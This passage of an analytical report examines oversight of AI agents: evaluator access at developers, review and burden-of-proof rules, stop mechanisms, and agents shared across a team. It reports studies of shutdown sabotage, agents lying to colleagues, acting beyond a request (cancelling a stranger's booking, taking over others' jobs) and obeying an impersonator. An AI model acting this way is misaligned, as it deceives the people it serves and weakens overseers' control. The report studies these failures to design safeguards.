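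Because an agent appears in every case, an arbiter who files disputes by the rule behind them can also recognise the tenth objection to the sixty-day rule as part of a pattern, which Dana cannot do with one account. Galanter suggested organising one-shotters into groups that could act as repeat players. A staff committee could do this by collecting objections, keeping the evidence from old cases and choosing which objections to press. Galanter called his article speculative and wrote about people and organisations, so applying his argument to AI agents extends it to a kind of party he did not consider.

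### Evaluators inside the developers

The most ambitious attempts at independent scrutiny in late 2026 examine the companies that develop AI models. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, which it fixed in advance according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

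In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Its protocols include disclosure periods, so the company can request a delay before an assessor publishes. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

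| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A separate agreed scope for each assessor |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No access to internal Slack messages, and OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
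| Publication | No company veto, and METR can publicly dispute redactions | OpenAI can seek redactions and delays, and assessors can report how redactions affect their conclusions |

METR works under both arrangements, so its independence depends partly on the contract it signs. The terms also vary within each company. Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators. METR has the highest, while evaluators in the lowest need approval to publish. Comparing METR's terms at Anthropic with those of all OpenAI's assessors is therefore somewhat too favorable to Anthropic. Both companies also choose who evaluates them.

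OpenAI's terms limit what assessors can publish from employee testimony as well as from documents. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have no other way to study. But Transluce's unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that committee can also hear disputes about access. OpenAI told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

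These evaluators judge developers and do not hear individual complaints, so Dana's customer could not ask METR to restore its offer. The published terms also do not let the evaluators order a developer to change anything. Their influence comes from what they publish, so redactions and delays matter a great deal. If they found that a model often misreports its own actions, Dana could still cite that finding when the agent's supplier insists that the log must be right.

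### When a reviewer may overrule the agent

An arbiter with binding authority to correct any mistake can also overturn any correct decision. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) measured this trade-off by having one AI model review another's proposals under two policies. Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation takes effect whenever software can parse the response. Under an evidence gate, it takes effect only if the reviewer supplies a record showing that the proposal breaks a binding rule and that the replacement complies. Software checks the record against the task data, and the original proposal stands if there is no valid record. Ali applied both policies to the same reviews, so only the reviewer's authority differed.

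Each task offered seven options. The proposal had to satisfy a binding constraint first and then achieve the best overall result. It could therefore be correct, violating (it broke the constraint) or suboptimal (it complied, but a better option existed). The effect of replacing broad override with the gate is

Δ = π_C δ_C + π_V δ_V + π_U δ_U

where C, V and U stand for correct, violating and suboptimal proposals. Each π is the share of proposals of that kind, and each δ is the change in the chance of ending up with the best option. Ali tested 96 tasks of each kind in two domains, one about choosing policies and one about choosing portfolios of public projects.

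| Domain | Reviewer | δ for correct proposals | δ for violating proposals | δ for suboptimal proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Qwen3-8B | +88.5 points | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policies | Mistral-Small-24B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolios | Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolios | Mistral-Small-24B | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

With broad override, each reviewer spoiled 85 of the 96 correct policy proposals, while the gate protected all of them. In the portfolio tasks, the gate lost 51 to 87.5 points on suboptimal proposals because it prevents reviewers from improving proposals that already comply. The rules determine the direction of both effects, so only their sizes are empirical findings.

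With Mistral's results on portfolios, the formula gives the gate a gain of 0.80 × 40.6 − 0.15 × 87.5 ≈ 19 points if 80 per cent of proposals are correct, 5 per cent violating and 15 per cent suboptimal. If only 50 per cent are correct and 45 per cent are suboptimal, the gate loses about 19 points. A gate is therefore better for an agent that is usually right, and broad override is better when a good reviewer can often improve the agent's work.

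Ali also let the reviewers keep, replace or escalate each proposal. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals but also kept 19 of 48 violating ones. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model escalated any case, so giving reviewers the option to escalate does not ensure that they will use it.

The percentages should not guide a real workplace, because the models were small and compressed and the tasks were synthetic, with a few fixed options and answers that software could check. A company could still use the formula with its own figures, which it would get by checking a sample of the agent's decisions and how reviewers handled them.

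An evidence gate for people would make Dana's objection binding only if she proved that the agent broke a rule. That works for her complaint about the use of her name, because the message in her sent folder proves it. It works badly for her claim that the account was live if the decisive email is in a mailbox that only the agent has read. The gate would then block her objection just as it would an unfounded one, because neither comes with a record. Ali's reviewers did not have this problem because they saw the same task information as the model they reviewed.

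### Shifting the burden of proof

When the agent holds the evidence, the arbiter can require the agent to prove its case. In the earlier example based on Shin's analysis, putting the burden of proof on the better-informed agent made the manager's rulings much more accurate. But if an unsupported objection were enough to impose that burden, anyone could hold up any action without losing anything.

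A two-step rule avoids this. Dana first gives a specific, checkable reason, such as the dates of her two calls. The agent must then produce records showing that the account was dead, and if it cannot, Dana wins. European discrimination law uses a similar rule. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove there was none.

The arbiter also has to decide how strong the proof must be, which depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose wrongly retiring a live account costs $300 and keeping a dead one open costs $20 in wasted reminders. If *p* is the probability that the account is live, the manager should side with Dana when 300*p* > 20(1 − *p*), which is when *p* is above about 6 per cent. The agent should therefore need very strong evidence to retire an account. If it had instead frozen a payment it suspected was fraudulent,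 wrongly releasing the money could cost more than wrongly holding it, and the person objecting should need more evidence.

Shifting the burden also gives companies a reason to keep records, because a missing log then counts against the agent they run. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, applies this idea to compensation claims for harm from defective products. If a court orders a company to disclose relevant evidence and the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. That law would not help with a lost renewal offer, but Dana's employer could adopt the same presumption in its own procedure. The presumption works only if the agent cannot write the missing evidence afterwards.

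### Separating judgement from enforcement

In *Federalist No. 78* (1788), Alexander Hamilton argued that courts were the least dangerous branch of government because they had only judgement and relied on the executive to carry out their rulings. An AI arbiter could likewise decide disputes without access to customer records. Someone who manipulated it would get a bad ruling but no direct control over the accounts, and other people could catch the mistake before it took effect.

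With this separation, whoever carries out the ruling can ignore it or do it badly. The agent itself is a poor choice for the job because it may undo the ruling later. If the manager tells it to restore Dana's account, it may change the record to "renewing" and then, on its next run, apply the sixty-day rule and change it back.

Simple software with a fixed set of operations would be safer. For example, it could restore a record to an earlier version, hold outgoing messages and exempt an account from a rule. It would carry out the arbiter's ruling without reconsidering it and notify Dana when it was done. Measures that are easy to reverse could take effect at once, while permanent ones, such as deleting records, would wait until the time for an appeal had passed. If an outside supplier controls the sixty-day rule, the company also needs a contract that obliges the supplier to act on a ruling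 by a deadline, because the ruling would not otherwise bind the supplier.

### Letting objections add up

An evidence gate gives an unproven objection no weight, and broad override can let it decide the case. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, developed a method between the two called Calibrated Collective Oversight. The agent scores each possible action by how useful it seems. Several overseers, which can be people or weaker models, also score each action. The method adds up how far their scores differ from the ones they give a cautious default, such as doing nothing. It then picks the action with the highest value of

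usefulness − λ × total difference

where λ (lambda) sets how much the objections count. Suppose the overseers score the sales agent's options by how worrying they are, from 0 to 1.

| Option | Usefulness to the agent | Dana's concern | Manager's concern | Monitor's concern | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Send a reminder | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
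| Withdraw the offer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

With λ at 0.1, withdrawing the offer scores highest, at 0.9 − 0.11 = 0.79. Once λ exceeds 0.3, sending a reminder scores highest. Dana doesn't have to prove anything, but she can't veto an option. Someone who finds every option equally worrying, including doing nothing, adds no penalty, so people who object to everything have less influence.

After each action, the method adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, α is the rate of harm the company will tolerate, and η sets the step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. If the withdrawal did harm, λ would rise from 0.1 to 0.385, and the agent would send a reminder instead the next time it faced the same situation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed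 α if the default is harmless and the overseers' scores always distinguish it from the other options.

Researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. An agent wrote three patches for each, and in half of the cases the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models reviewed each patch, and each saw only four other files from the project. With a target of 5 per cent, the method accepted a flawed patch in 5.0 per cent of cases. But it solved only 14.3 per cent of the problems, compared with 12.0 per cent for always choosing the most cautious patch and 29.0 per cent for always choosing the most thorough one. It lost most of the benefit of the stronger work, probably because the reviewers could not reliably tell which patches had flaws.

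The formula would need to be changed before people could use it for complaints. It penalizes any difference from the default, so if Dana thought an action was much better than doing nothing, her approval would add to the penalty. Counting only concerns would fix this, but then an action that worried nobody would carry no penalty, and the proof would no longer apply to it.

The method also needs someone to find out whether each action did harm, which is often the point in dispute. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee holds despite some delay and random error in these reports, but a biased arbiter who recorded no harm would steadily lower λ until the objections had no effect. The guarantee also covers only the average. In the example, six harmless actions would bring λ back below 0.3, and the agent could then withdraw another live customer's offer while staying within its 5 per cent limit,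 so that customer would still need someone to hear its complaint.

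## Who may stop an agent, and whether it stops

Complaints, escalated cases and arbiters' hearings all need a ruling before anything changes, whereas someone can stop an agent first and leave the argument about whether that was right until afterwards. Stopping first suits an agent that acts faster than anyone can hold a hearing. OpenAI relied on users being able to stop ChatGPT's agent mode when it told them they were in control.

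A stop button is enough only if someone sees the danger, has permission to press the button and decides to press it. Pressing it must also end the whole activity and do no more harm than the agent would have done. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that stopping is as much a legal and institutional practice as a technical one, and divides it into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | In the sales team |
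|---|---|---|
| Technical affordances | What can people interrupt, and how quickly? | A dashboard button pauses the agent |
| Interruption authority | Who may interrupt it? | The manager may, but Dana may not |
| Epistemic triggers | What evidence justifies a stop? | The company has never said |
| Epistemic standing | Whose knowledge counts? | Dana's phone calls count only if the manager accepts them |

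### A button that nobody pressed

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

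The escalator did well on all four dimensions. The button worked at once, anyone could press it, the danger was plain to see and recognising it took no expertise. Some riders briefly pulled at McCluskey, so they were willing to help, but none of them reached for the button. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. We can't tell from two incidents whether the campaign made the difference, since the first death was also in the news, but a reminder takes little effort. A company could likewise have its staff practise pausing an agent before they need to.

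Making a stop button prominent also invites misuse. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would make riders fall. It put up signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Improper use of the alarm on British trains is an offence, yet one operator recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018.

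### From escalators to agents

The escalator is the simplest of Perez's four paradigms of interruption. A process plant is harder to stop because its equipment may hold chemicals under heat and pressure. Cutting the power suddenly can cause the release that the operator wanted to prevent, so trained staff have to shut the plant down in a set order. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Similarly, Dana could recommend stopping the agent and her manager could order it, provided that somebody has to answer Dana's recommendation.

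A train that stops can be hit by the one behind it, so in 1898 London's Metropolitan Railway told its guards to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile behind a stalled train and lay small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. An AI agent, by contrast, usually carries on unless someone intervenes. A security executive in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommends time-limited credentials, which make stopping the default for agents too. The agent's access to mail or customer records lapses unless someone renews it, so a stop doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but work also halts if someone forgets to renew.

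Railways also show that people need to know whether a stop has worked. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, and it worked, but they saw no response and nobody told them it had worked. They could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Similarly, if Dana asks for a halt and hears nothing, she may start changing records by hand while the agent is still editing them.

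An AI agent, Perez's fourth paradigm, can present all these difficulties at once. People may have to follow steps in a safe order to stop it and coordinate several companies, and the agent may work around the halt.

### When the activity carries on elsewhere

An agent's activity can be hard to stop simply because it runs through machines and accounts that different companies control. A person with complete control of one machine or account may be unable to end it. Perez identifies six places where people can halt an agent, none of which is sufficient alone.

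| Where the halt happens | Who usually controls it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | Instructions it has already issued |
| Connections to tools | The company using the agent | Attempts to reach the same goal with another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | A copy of the program started elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The program and the tool calls it has already made |
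| The processors | A chip maker or regulator | Processors already in use, since export controls cover buying them rather than running them |
| The power supply | A utility or data centre | Effects in other systems, possibly with the logs damaged |

Suppose the sales agent has scheduled forty withdrawal messages for eleven o'clock, and the manager presses pause at ten. The model produces nothing more, but the mail server still sends all forty messages at eleven. The mail administrator could have cleared the queue, but nobody told him about the problem. The agent didn't resist, and the manager did everything her dashboard allowed. None of the halts in the table would recall messages that customers had already received.

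Agents sometimes resist being shut down. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues with more than 100,000 trials of thirteen models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. Most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above the user's message. Those situations were artificial. In a benchmark built from more realistic, benign scenarios, the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16 per cent, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehaviour it covered. The experiments show that a company can't rely on an instruction alone to stop an agent, but they don't measure how often deployed agents resist.

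Stopping an agent is easier because the model is separate from the program that runs it. The model can only request that an email be sent, and ordinary software with access to a mail account has to send it. Revoking that access works whatever the model produces, as long as the agent can't restore it. The Off-Switch Game gives an agent a reason to allow a halt if it is uncertain about what people want, but revoking access works even without that uncertainty.

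An agent can also stop too readily. In a case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. It did so, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him. An agent that accepts orders from anyone can give a stranger control. Software outside the agent should check who issued the command and whether that person is authorized to give it.

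### Stopping agents without knowing whose they are

The victim of an agent's action may be able to stop it without knowing who runs the agent. When about 700 of OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

Hugging Face had what it needed on each of Perez's four dimensions. It could block activity on its own systems, it needed nobody's permission to do so, it saw enough evidence there, and its security team was competent to judge that evidence. If it had first needed the operator's consent, it would have gone four days with nobody to ask. Rules for stopping an agent should therefore not require the person under attack to identify the agent's owner.

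This kind of stop protects only the systems that the defender controls. Hugging Face could shut the agents out, but it couldn't halt them at their source or stop them from trying another target. The defender also has to notice the intrusion. Australia had the same right to defend its Medicare portal, but its systems didn't detect the breach, and it heard about it from OpenAI 83 days later. On a smaller scale, Dana's customer can block the agent's emails, but that won't restore its renewal offer.

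### What has stopped harmful AI systems

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents under rules he had fixed beforehand. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of these incidents, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system before the harm was complete. In one, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but corrections made after the harm didn't count as stops.

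Companies withdrew the system in 76 of the 241 stops, government agencies intervened in 58, courts intervened in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut it off in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system accounted for only the remaining 32, or 13 per cent of the stops and less than 3 per cent of all the incidents.

Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases, someone could have stopped the system but nobody did, as at Davis station. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible, but people lacked either the legal or institutional authority to use existing means or the technical means themselves.

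| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| All harms | 506 | 126 |
| AI agents only (also counted above) | 5 | 30 |

Courts and agencies could have stopped using the COMPAS risk scores, but authority was missing because no institution had the job of suspending them. When a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry trailer in 2016, the technical means to stop were missing because its cameras could not distinguish the trailer from a bright sky.

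The 80 per cent figure describes reported incidents, not all uses of AI. Stops that prevent harm rarely make the news, so the database probably misses many of them. The figure depends only modestly on how doubtful cases are coded. Perez coded them against his own argument, and coding them the other way would raise the figure to about 86 per cent.

The finding about missing authority is much less secure. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent of cases, which scores 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed the classification of five. His rules also classed deepfakes and similar content on platforms as cases of missing authority, although reliably screening such content isn't technically feasible either. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases.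 Counting those cases as technically infeasible instead would cut the share with missing authority from 80 to 41 per cent.

The result for AI agents goes in the opposite direction, but it is based on 35 incidents. Of the 30 in which the technical means were missing, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and 6 software agents. These incidents are therefore weak evidence about a sales agent, whose mail access an administrator can revoke in a minute. Agents were also stopped somewhat more often than simpler systems, in 32 per cent of incidents compared with 18 per cent, perhaps because they are more dangerous or because institutions are warier of them.

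### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can bring them to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The organisation using the system has to assign people to oversee it. But the Act doesn't define a safe state or specify what evidence should lead someone to press the button, and no public authority may press it. Article 26(5) requires the organisation to suspend use if it has reason to consider that following the instructions for use may create a risk, so the organisation itself decides whether it has to stop.

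Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but *Regulating AI Agents* points out that they aren't necessarily high-risk. The sales agent probably isn't high-risk, so the Act would not require it to have a stop button. For some high-risk systems, the postponed duties don't begin until 2 August 2028.

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks on AI and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. Three of those apply to a system while it is running: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and an older Korean law on information technology. Under the Korean law, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Giving the power to every agency leaves it unclear which one should act. The other four laws mostly suspend a service or its use. Perez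 left out rules for particular activities, such as vehicle codes, some of which let officials take automated vehicles off the road, so his count doesn't cover every legal power to stop an AI system.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would cover systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from the technology. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users and shut the system down. After an incident such as sabotage of a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that killed ten people, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, and officials could check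 whether it had obeyed. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government could order a shutdown under this bill, but the company would carry it out and officials would get no direct access to its servers. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in an internal test. OpenAI could therefore argue that the exclusion covers the intrusion. The counter-argument is that a test is no longer in a controlled environment once its agents reach another company.

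A Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch but let companies decide when to use it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track it in September. He objected that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis.

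Company policies add little. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding development or deployment, but not for halting a model already running. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct mainly covers the model's own behaviour. It would require models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to revise it to guide development from 2027. Even if a model followed the code perfectly, someone would still need the right to stop it, and the forty messages in the mail queue would still go out.

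### Stopping wrongly and starting again

A stop can cause harm even when the person ordering it has good reasons. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. Because it could not sort users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone, which cut off far more people than the order covered. Fable 5 returned worldwide nineteen days later.

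A halted system can also be dangerous. In July 2013, firefighters at Nantes in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and followed railway instructions to shut down its locomotive. The air brakes then lost pressure, and the crew had set too few hand brakes to hold the train. It rolled into Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and killed 47 people. An agent halted while moving customer records between two systems could leave some accounts in neither. Putting the sales agent in a safe state might mean completing or reversing the current edit, holding all outgoing mail and preserving the log.

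Narrow stops reduce the cost of a mistaken stop, so a company can let more people use them. Suppose holding one withdrawal message for two hours costs $15 in delay, and wrongly retiring a live account costs $300. The hold is worthwhile if the account has more than a 5 per cent chance of being live. Pausing the whole agent costs $5,000, which would not be worthwhile for one account even if Dana were certain it was live. The company could therefore let every account manager hold a message without permission and reserve the full pause for the manager. Lieu, a Democratic congressman and sponsor of the House bill, similarly wants officials to restrict a model first and shut it down only if restrictions are not enough. But a narrow stop gives a fault time to spread if the agent can reach the same result another way.

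Stopping every copy of an agent is sometimes right. In 2019, regulators grounded all Boeing 737 MAX aircraft after two crashes, before anyone had established the cause, which turned out to be a design fault. By contrast, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a US court blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Copies of an agent that all apply the same sixty-day rule are more like the aircraft than the rigs, so one clear failure can justify suspending the rule everywhere.

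The order grounding the 737 MAX set no end date. It lasted twenty months, until the US regulator had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such conditions for returning to service. A company could ask the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider an order, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

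Perez proposes that emergency orders expire after a short period unless officials renew them on fresh evidence, and that officials specify in each order who may certify that the conditions for restarting are met. Expiry protects companies from a mistaken order that nobody revisits, but it could also let an unrepaired system restart because an official missed a deadline. The sales team could let Dana's hold on a message lapse after two hours unless the manager extended it, because at that point nobody has established that the agent was wrong. After a confirmed error, the team could keep the sixty-day rule off until someone had corrected it and tested it on past accounts, including Dana's. If head office judges the manager by how many accounts the agent clears, somebody else should approve the restart.

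## Oversight where people and agents share a workspace

Most controls on an agent are designed for one person giving it orders. The sales agent works in a chat channel that the manager shares with eight account managers and a colleague from finance. On Monday the manager asks it to clear out quiet accounts, Dana asks it to leave her accounts alone until the end of the quarter, and the colleague from finance asks it to withdraw unused discounts. The agent can't satisfy all three, though each speaks for the same principal, the company.

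Rank settles only part of this conflict. The manager outranks Dana, so the manager decides whether the team clears quiet accounts at all. But Dana knows which of her accounts are quiet, and an agent that always followed the more senior person would ignore what she knows. In a shared workspace, the agent may also affect colleagues who asked it for nothing, for example by editing their documents, booking their time or writing to customers in their names.

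The simplest answer is to make one person, the owner, responsible for the agent and to count only the owner's objections. In the sales team, that would be the manager. The agent would then take orders from one person and everyone else would know whom to complain to, but Dana could only give advice.

### Disputes over who controls the agent

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) reports on a shared agent at a large technology company. Over five months, more than 20 teams gave "Team Agent" access to their chats and documents. It filed bugs, scheduled meetings and summarised discussions, often without being asked. Some co-authors built the agent, but researchers who had no part in building it conducted and analysed the interviews. They interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, deliberately recruiting both admirers and critics, so the interviews show what kinds of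 dispute arise but not how common they are.

Nobody was sure who could correct the agent. One participant compared it to an intern with "nine people on the team telling them what they should be doing". Another said that when an engineering lead told the agent in a team-wide channel to stop talking, it messaged the lead privately to ask for such feedback in private. The lead was impressed and shared the message with the group, but the agent hadn't said whether it would stop. The first participant complained that the agent would agree to respond less often when told to, but the participant had no idea where it had stored the instruction.

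The agent also caused problems for people who had delegated nothing to it. It mistook differences between versions of a document for errors and left so many comments that a group of developers lost much of a morning to them. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. When a colleague asked how a poster was coming along, it posted a link to the unfinished draft, which its author had not wanted anyone to see. The agent had access to everything it used in these cases, so an access check would not have flagged any of them.

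Even getting consent from a whole team was hard. Teams could limit the agent's private messages to an approved list of people, yet one participant who received them didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to them. Some people responded by moving sensitive conversations to chats the agent could not read. That protects their privacy, but the agent then acts on less information, and an arbiter may later find no record of what people knew.

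### Whether the owner's objection is enough

Limiting an agent to a single source of orders protects it from strangers. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, chat access, files and a command line, and some of them tried to make the agents misbehave. The eleven case studies include agents that disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions and obeyed people who were not their owners. They show that such failures happen, but not how often. They are still a good reason to let only a few people give an agent new goals.

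Someone who can object to an agent's action only by putting it on hold cannot make the agent do anything new, so misusing that power can delay work but doesn't leak a file or delete a record. A company can therefore strictly limit who instructs its agent while letting many more people object to what it does.

Oversight in a shared workspace needs to be open to people other than the agent's owner, because the owner may have no reason to object. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another member's booking, which the man had not asked for and the agent could not undo. The man got what he wanted, and the member who lost the booking was the one with a grievance.

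An agent may also give its owner a different account from the one it gives colleagues. Taraz and colleagues simulated a company in which four employees let their personal agents divide up the next round of work. Alice and Carol have each told friends in confidence that they refuse to work with Bob, who has harassed them, but one of them must work with him. A fifth agent acts for their manager, and the agents running the discussion keep asking for reasons. Alice's agent can be honest, keep her secret or get her the task she wants, but not all three.

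Of 140 agents built on open-weight models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of those, 107 gave colleagues a false or misleading reason, such as claiming that Alice was well suited to a task she had privately said she would fail at. Nobody had told the agents to deceive. In a stricter version of the test, an instruction never to lie on the employee's behalf made little difference. With the instruction, 28 of 100 agents made false claims, compared with 30 without it.

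The agents were more candid with the employees they represented. The researchers read the reasoning of 38 agents that had revealed a secret. Most admitted it in their reports to their own employee, though about five played it down. In 19 of 70 runs, Bob's agent concluded that a colleague was avoiding him. Its final report told him so in 16 of those runs and hinted at it in the other three. All these findings come from one scenario, designed to put honesty under pressure. But if workplace agents behave similarly, Dana should not rely on the reason the sales agent gives her, and anyone judging her complaint should also read what the agent told the manager.

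Agents can also make promises that bind their owners. In the same simulation, 31 of 180 agents offered one of their owner's colleagues a favour, such as reviewing the colleague's work, that the owner had not authorised and would have had to deliver. The owner is the affected party here and needs a way to withdraw a promise before somebody relies on it.

### One agent each, or one for everybody

When people give one agent conflicting orders, giving each person a separate agent mostly moves the conflict to the resources that the agents share. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios. In one group of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each want a queue of computing jobs finished overnight, but their shared budget is too small to run every job. The score is the value of the completed work as a share of the highest value achievable.

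| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everybody | 64% | 32% |
| One agent each, able to message one another | 30% | 12% |
| One agent each, without messages | 7% | 2% |

In larger teams, most agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen members, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model.

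GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. The owner of an agent that did this would therefore be satisfied, and so would a manager who watched the team's total output. Only the researcher whose job was stopped or shrunk would have a reason to object, and under an owner-only rule that objection would not count.

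A single agent for everybody does better on these scores, but it holds everyone's information and controls the whole budget, the position that Borah's "king" agents abused. Adding a lead to the separate agents looks safer. Paliskara and colleagues gave some teams an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only this lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version beat the leaderless team at every size, so an adviser can improve coordination without controlling the budget.

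Sometimes a written order of priorities is enough. In another group of scenarios, four users each wanted a software fix merged before a deadline that not all of them could meet. Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities did about as well without a lead as with one. The sales manager could write down that a live negotiation takes priority over clearing accounts, and clearing accounts over withdrawing discounts. That would settle Monday's conflict if the agent can tell which negotiations are live.

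Sharing information doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, an agent had to fit in an urgent patient by moving a routine appointment, and succeeded only if the displaced patient got a new one. When callers gave the facts piece by piece, Opus 5 teams missed some urgent patients. In 57 per cent of those cases, the agent responsible already had every fact that made the patient urgent. Firmer instructions did much to fix this. The researchers told agents not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on what relatives told them and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5.

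### Answering for decisions that someone else made

Naming someone as an agent's owner makes them responsible for it without giving them power over it. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States about AI systems that recommend diagnoses, approve loans or assign work. Not all of these systems were agents, but they raise the same question of who makes a decision and who is accountable for it.

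| Setting | Who decides in practice | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
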